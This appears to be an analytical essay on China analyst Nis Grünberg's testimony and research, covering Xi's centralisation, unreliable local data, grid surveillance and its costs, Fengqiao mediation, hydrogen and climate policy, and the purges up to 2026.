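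Grünberg argued that people with personal or professional ties to Xi, or a record of supporting Xi's policies, were overrepresented among promoted officials, but he gave no figures. He thought the anti-corruption campaign was a serious effort against graft that Xi also used to break up rival networks. He expected promotions in local government to follow set procedures more closely, with a few fixed requirements, such as keeping the peace, and many flexible ones.

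The commissioners were most interested in his claim that China's leaders cannot rely on their own data. Local officials advance by meeting targets, above all for growth and stability, so they have good reason to make the numbers look better. Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, had warned publicly that officials stressed good news and played down bad news. Even Li Keqiang, then premier, reportedly had his own way of estimating growth. The party also has secret reporting channels, but Grünberg did not know whether these were more reliable.

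Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland asked what this meant for local government debt. Grünberg answered that Beijing often does not know how much local governments owe, because they borrow through shell companies and keep rolling the loans over. Ang thought concealment mattered less than the tax system, which sends most revenue to Beijing and leaves local governments to borrow to pay for what they have to provide.

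Shih disagreed in part. He argued that the offices of the party commissions collect information from the grass roots, and that Xi has made clear he will hold officials responsible if they hide a problem and it leads to unrest. Shih also argued that China could not have contained Covid-19 if its leaders had been badly informed. But Ang had reminded the commission that officials covered up the first outbreak, and an epidemic soon becomes impossible to hide, while debt can stay hidden for years. Shih's own written testimony also warned that advisers might tell Xi what he wanted to hear, and suggested that officials had caused recent defaults by property developers by being too zealous in carrying out his call to reduce debt. Shih's and Ang's views were therefore fairly close. Information seems to reach the top quickly in an emergency and much less reliably when a problem grows slowly.

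Commissioner Michael Wessel asked whether China's opening of its financial sector to foreign firms was real reform, and both Shih and Grünberg thought it was not. Shih said foreign asset managers could earn fees in China without changing how its markets worked, and Beijing could expel them at any time. Shih allowed one exception, the trading links between Hong Kong and the mainland exchanges, which had forced the bond market to open a little more. Grünberg compared finance with carmaking, where China had welcomed wholly foreign-owned investment when it brought technology, skills and growth. He agreed with Wessel that opening was therefore a tool of economic policy and not of reform.

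Teets's evidence on local government fills a gap in Grünberg's testimony, which had not covered how far Xi had cut back the provinces' freedom in carrying out policy. Teets found that local officials kept their discretion where Beijing had no strong priority and lost it where Beijing did. Centralisation had reduced corruption and made enforcement more consistent, which many citizens liked, but it had also lowered morale and discouraged local experiments. On pollution, Teets and Gao Xiang had found periods of weak enforcement followed by periods in which officials closed factories regardless of the jobs lost or the progress a factory had made. A richer province can get its firms to invest in cleaner equipment, but the same rule applied at the same speed in a poor one may put people out of work. Grünberg had been warning about this loss of flexibility since 2019, but his own studies covered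 central bodies and could not show its local effects.

He advised Congress to spend more on understanding China. He argued that as access to people and data narrowed, governments needed "patient" research that could develop new sources and methods, and better links between universities, think tanks and officials. He acknowledged that, as a think tank employee, he was biased on this point. Shih also asked for more funding for language teaching and China studies, and recommended regular high-level diplomatic meetings because Xi's attention was limited and nationalist advisers might otherwise occupy it.

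### The commission's report and the party congress

In its 2022 annual report, the commission adapted the table from 2019 and quoted Grünberg's description of the CCDR as the "powerhouse" of Xi's policymaking. It also relied on his testimony for how the CCDR ranks against the State Council and differs from the party's finance commission. The report counted nine commissions and groups under Xi, slightly fewer than Grünberg had, and four under Hu.

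The report also recommended a new federally funded centre to translate Chinese documents and keep them in a public collection, replacing one that closed in 2015. This is consistent with Grünberg's advice, but there is no good reason to credit him with it, because he had not proposed such a centre and Shih had made a similar plea for language skills.

At the party congress in October 2022, Xi won a third term as leader and his allies filled the new Politburo Standing Committee. Grünberg had written in 2021 that Xi would stay for at least another five years and that no successor was in sight. This prediction was correct but not a hard one to make, since the commissioners and other witnesses at the January hearing also expected a third term. The make-up of the new leadership is better evidence for his view that loyalty had become decisive in top promotions.

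His forecast for the economy in the months before the congress was less accurate. He had expected the leadership to put stability first, and thought this could make it somewhat more pragmatic and flexible than Xi's speeches suggested. By his account, it did postpone some unpopular measures, such as a wider property tax. But it kept strict Covid-19 controls, the policy with the greatest economic cost that year, in place up to the congress.

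## Party presence in daily life, climate policy and press commentary, to 2026

China dropped its strict Covid-19 controls within three months of the October 2022 congress, after protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. In March 2023 the party created a Central Society Work Department to reach people and firms it had little hold over. Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey (2025), in *Serving the People by Controlling Them*, place the department in a third stage of Xi's rule. Xi first brought the state under the party, then tightened control over the private economy, especially technology companies. In his third term he is sending the party back into neighbourhoods, small firms and villages.

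In their account, this presence faded under Xi's predecessors as state companies shrank and stopped organising their workers' lives in the way the Daqing oil work unit once had. Those leaders never decided to give it up. Xi wants it back because growth is slowing and relations with the West are worse, and the leadership now expects people to support its goals actively rather than just obey, as it once did.

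Grünberg and his co-authors draw on party and government documents, state media, news reports, job descriptions and other scholars' studies, but cite no interviews or surveys of their own. These sources give a good picture of what the party has told its officials to do, but much less information about how residents respond.

### Small firms and delivery drivers

The Society Work Department promotes party cells in small private firms and industry associations. It also steers charities and volunteers, who number 235 million according to the party journal *Qiushi*. It oversees the national bureau that handles petitions, which are complaints citizens bring to the authorities. Petitions give the party early signs of anger over unpaid wages, working conditions and lost savings.

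The Society Work Department had a branch in every province by February 2024, but its work overlaps with that of older bodies. The United Front Work Department, which builds support for the party among non-members, already deals with private business. Grünberg's study of energy agencies found that new bodies often failed when older ones kept their powers, which is a reason for caution about the new department's prospects. It is better placed than most of those bodies, though, because it took over an existing bureau and has local branches.

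A 2021 guideline requires a party cell in any firm with at least 50 employees, however few of them are party members. Later policies extended party building to one-person firms and gig workers. Delivery drivers had held small protests over their conditions, and Grünberg and colleagues argue that the party wants to deal with such grievances before drivers organise on their own. Drivers also visit many homes every day, and the market regulator has issued rules for recruiting them to do party work and watch the neighbourhoods they serve.

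The party is far from having a cell in every firm. It has 5.2 million grassroots organisations, while China has 170 million small firms and self-employed businesses, so even if every organisation were in one of these businesses, they would cover only about 3 percent. Grünberg and his co-authors acknowledge that many small firms have no cell and that some cells exist only on paper, a more careful account than the 73 percent coverage figure in the 2021 MERICS volume. They are less careful about dates, attributing the rules on what a cell should do to 2019 although their own timeline lists a document with nearly the same title under 2012. Part of the recent push may therefore predate 2019.

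### Grid workers and digital surveillance

Grid management divides residential areas into small units whose assigned workers provide services and report on residents. Local governments began testing it in 2004, and it now officially covers nearly all residential areas. A grid usually has no more than a few hundred households. Its workers patrol the streets, check business licences, settle quarrels between neighbours and visit older or disabled people. They also keep records on residents, join police checks and look in on people who have complained to the authorities or whom officials consider a problem.

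Combining these jobs gives the party access that a police officer would not have. A worker who visits a disabled resident to arrange help can also notice who else is in the flat. Digital surveillance covers far more people than any patrol, but Grünberg and colleagues consider in-person work equally important because party members can persuade people and pass on the party's expectations as well as collect information. Patrol workers carry cameras and communication devices, and their reports give the security forces direct information about the community.

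This account of how the two kinds of surveillance fit together is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Grünberg and his co-authors rely on other scholars for the digital side, and they do not trace any piece of information from a grid worker to the police and then to an outcome. They call the digital system "seamlessly integrated" into daily life, which is a strong claim given how much China's local governments differ in money and skill.

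According to their figures, Shunyi, a Beijing district of about 1.3 million people, reported 4,681 grids in 2023, or about 280 residents in each. Nancai, a township within Shunyi, has 26 grids for 73,000 people, or about 2,800 in each. Either grid sizes vary tenfold within the district or the two governments count grids differently. Shunyi's workers recorded 234,000 tasks in the first three months of 2024, roughly one per worker every two days, so much of the patrolling and visiting probably goes unrecorded.

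### What the grids cost

Grünberg and his co-authors use Shunyi to estimate the national wage bill for grid workers. They multiply 4,500 workers by monthly pay of CNY 3,200 and by 12 months to get CNY 172.8 million a year, or about CNY 133 for each of Shunyi's 1.3 million residents. At that rate, the annual bill for China's 1.4 billion people would be about CNY 186 billion.

The arithmetic in yuan is correct, but the euro figure for the national total is wrong. The estimate for Shunyi, EUR 21 million, implies about 8.2 yuan to the euro. At that rate the national total would be about EUR 22.6 billion, but the published figure is EUR 14.4 billion. Shunyi's monthly wage bill is CNY 14.4 million, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

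Grünberg and colleagues admit in a note that one district is a weak basis for a national estimate. They chose Shunyi because it is a successful model with both urban and rural areas, and they warn that pay is higher in Shenzhen and much lower in the countryside. Readers can check the estimate against two other figures in the report. The authorities said that more than 4.5 million grid workers were enforcing quarantine rules during the pandemic, and most places pay between CNY 2,000 and 4,000 a month.

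| Basis of the estimate | Monthly pay (CNY) | National wages per year (CNY) |
|---|---|---|
| Shunyi with 4,500 workers, as published | 3,200 | 186 billion |
| Shunyi with 5,000 workers, the number in the report's own chart | 3,200 | 207 billion |
| 4.5 million workers nationally | 3,200 | 173 billion |
| 4.5 million workers nationally, low pay | 2,000 | 108 billion |
| 4.5 million workers nationally, high pay | 4,000 | 216 billion |

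The published estimate is fairly sound. Shunyi has one grid worker for every 289 residents, and the national figure of 4.5 million implies one for every 311, so the district's staffing is close to average. Pay is the larger uncertainty. The national figure may also include people who did the work only during the pandemic, in which case the total would be lower.

The estimate covers only wages, so the full cost, including equipment, buildings and training, is higher. But a town without grids would still have to pay people to inspect businesses and help disabled residents, and the estimate cannot separate the cost of those services from that of surveillance. CNY 133 per resident is only about EUR 16. It becomes a serious burden for a local government already deep in debt, which may cut the services before it cuts the reporting.

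### Settling disputes in the village

In 1963 Mao Zedong praised Fengqiao, a district in Zhejiang province, where officials had mobilised residents to identify and round up "reactionary elements". The party now uses the term "Fengqiao experience" for settling disputes locally with the help of volunteers, police and courts. Court officials travel around counties to mediate disputes over land, licences and contracts. In 2019 the Ministry of Public Security began naming "Fengqiao-style" police stations, and there are now more than 1,300. Fengqiao-style courts followed in 2022, partly to replace the authority of powerful families and clans.

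Mediation may give a resident a quick and free settlement, but the mediator may also work with the police. According to Grünberg and colleagues, grid workers and local informants are often the same people, and residents have a reason to correct their own behaviour before anyone reports it.

An exhibition on Fengqiao displays the slogan that small issues should not leave the village. Grünberg and his co-authors translate the next part as "big issues don't leave the county", although the Chinese word means a town, a level below the county. They print the Chinese for a third part, about not handing conflicts upward, but leave it untranslated. This part matters because officials told to keep disputes local have a reason to hide the ones they cannot settle. The Society Work Department is supposed to pass news of local tensions to the top, but the Fengqiao approach could worsen the unreliable local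 reporting that Grünberg described in his 2022 testimony. The report does not discuss this possible conflict.

### Compliance, money and the young

Like Grünberg's dissertation, the 2025 report uses Gramsci's idea of hegemony. The dissertation mistook a lack of opposition for support, but in the report he and his co-authors distinguish obedience from belief and warn that bringing society into line does not produce full commitment. This is a clear improvement, because people who merely obey may stop when the benefits run out.

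They still credit the party's mix of care, conviction and coercion with preventing organised opposition, though coercion alone might have done so. Comparing neighbourhoods with well-funded and badly funded grids would help show how much the care adds. Their claim that the Chinese people have never been so comprehensively administered is also doubtful, since by their own account the party under Mao controlled jobs, housing and even decisions about marriage.

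Their doubts about the future are better supported. Local governments are restructuring their debts while Beijing gives them more to do. Grid workers complain about low pay, dull patrols and endless reports, and some have faced violence from angry residents. Enforcing the Covid-19 rules also strained their relations with neighbours. Xi, whose generation grew up poor, calls on people to endure hardship for the nation, and many young people in the cities have answered with talk of "lying flat", or opting out of the race for success. Grünberg and colleagues therefore advise foreign observers to watch for passive resistance and gaps in public services. They do not say at what point these signs would mean the system was failing, so the forecast is hard to test.

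### Energy and climate

Grünberg has also written about climate policy, mostly between January 2021 and November 2023, according to the dated list in MERICS's *Climate and Environment*. Holzmann and Grünberg (2021), in *"Greening" China*, argued that China's leaders see climate change and pollution as real threats to the economy and to their own rule. They wrote that national policy was moving towards sustainability, but that weak incentives for local governments and individual industries had left a mixed record. Two months later, Zeit Online published an interview with Grünberg headlined "China knows: The climate crisis is real". An October 2021 interview with debate.energy described climate action as a matter for the country's leaders.

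In MERICS's *China's nascent green hydrogen sector* (June 2022), Grünberg and his colleague Alexander Brown examined an industry in which local governments were setting higher targets than the central government. Factories make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity, whereas China makes most of its hydrogen from coal and gas, with high carbon emissions. The national target was 100,000 to 200,000 tons of green hydrogen a year by 2025, but Inner Mongolia alone aimed for 500,000. State energy companies financed most of the early projects.

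The provinces' enthusiasm is hard to reconcile with Grünberg's 2019 warning that Xi's centralisation was stifling local initiative. Perhaps officials still experiment when Beijing approves of the goal and the project promises growth, but hold back when a policy mainly brings costs. Targets are also easy to announce, so the provinces' plans are better evidence of ambition than of output.

Brown and Grünberg were sceptical about China's apparent lead in hydrogen research. China filed more hydrogen patents than the rest of the world combined, but subsidies encouraged people to file worthless ones. In 2019 China had 40 inventions registered in several countries, against 193 for the European Union and 138 for the United States. Their production figures are less convincing. They put green hydrogen at about 1 percent of the 33 million tons of hydrogen China produces a year, which would be 330,000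 tons, but also cite an industry estimate of 100,000 tons of capacity. Grünberg repeated the 1 percent figure in a January 2023 MERICS video, *Nis Grünberg on China's hydrogen ambitions in the global green technology race*.

They expected green hydrogen to match the price of dirtier hydrogen "within a few years". Four years later, Patel and Teo (2026), in *Q&A*, still found hydrogen, especially green hydrogen, expensive and inefficient to produce in China, with little incentive to use it. The forecast of continued state support has been more accurate. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 lists hydrogen as an industry of the future, and a new support programme followed, according to Eco-Business' *China's new hydrogen push could be a step towards cleaner steel*. An expert quoted there warned that subsidies cannot sustain the industry indefinitely if steelmakers and their customers do not want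 the cleaner product.

In January 2022 Grünberg published a comment headlined "Green-tech rivalry will complicate US-China climate cooperation". China suspended climate talks with the US that August over Taiwan, not green-tech rivalry, and the talks resumed in November.

After the COP27 climate summit that month, Pongratz and Grünberg explained in *Getting China to engage on climate change* that Beijing had not offered a stronger target because it sets climate policy on the schedule of its own Five-Year Plans. Xi also wants a working renewable system before the country gives up coal. They thought the delay reflected worries about energy security and that China could still reach peak emissions by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2060. The newest plan fits their account of coal. In February 2026, their colleague Johanna Krebs described it as raising climate objectives while accepting a continued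 role for coal.

They advised Germany and the EU to form climate partnerships with developing countries, which would force China to do more to keep its credibility there. They also recommended technical cooperation on power grids, carbon pricing and efficient buildings, away from high-level politics. The first proposal assumed that Europe could take the lead. By December 2025, Krebs was writing that China had come to dominate the climate discourse, as an advocate of poorer countries and a supplier of green technology. By contrast, in MERICS's *Nis Grünberg on EU-China climate cooperation*, an undated video made in the wake of the pandemic, Grünberg said China looked to the EU for the best solutions.

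### German policy and the purges

Grünberg and the economist Max Zenglein briefed journalists on 11 April 2024, before Chancellor Olaf Scholz's trip to China, according to MERICS's *Germany-China*. The next day MERICS published a call for a more self-confident German policy, written by Zenglein alone. MERICS lists Wendy Chang rather than Grünberg as a specialist on artificial intelligence, and Grünberg's known public work discusses technology in terms of the party's control of firms and society.

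His views on elite politics have faced a harder test since 2022. The anti-corruption campaign, which he had considered both genuine and useful to Xi against rivals, has grown to a scale not seen since Mao, according to the introduction to Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counted 33 party expulsions on 29 October 2026, after which only two of the seven seats on the commission that commands the armed forces were filled.

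In November the authorities placed Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, under investigation. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, do not know why, but ask whether Xi is removing possible challengers before the next party congress in autumn 2027. Chen had joined the Politburo in October 2022, when the choice of new leaders seemed to confirm Grünberg's view that loyalty decides top appointments. Xi may have misjudged Chen, changed what he expects of allies, or learnt of real corruption. Whatever the reason, loyalty seems to explain promotions better than it explains who stays in office.

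The purges also make Grünberg's older warning about frightened officials more relevant. In May 2024 he and Grzegorz Stec published a report on Chinese think tanks, listed by MERICS as *Whispering advice, roaring praises*. If experts already gave their advice quietly then, they have even less reason to speak up now. The succession was already open when Grünberg wrote about it in 2021. Chen's fall makes it even harder to predict, because the Shanghai post has led to higher office before.
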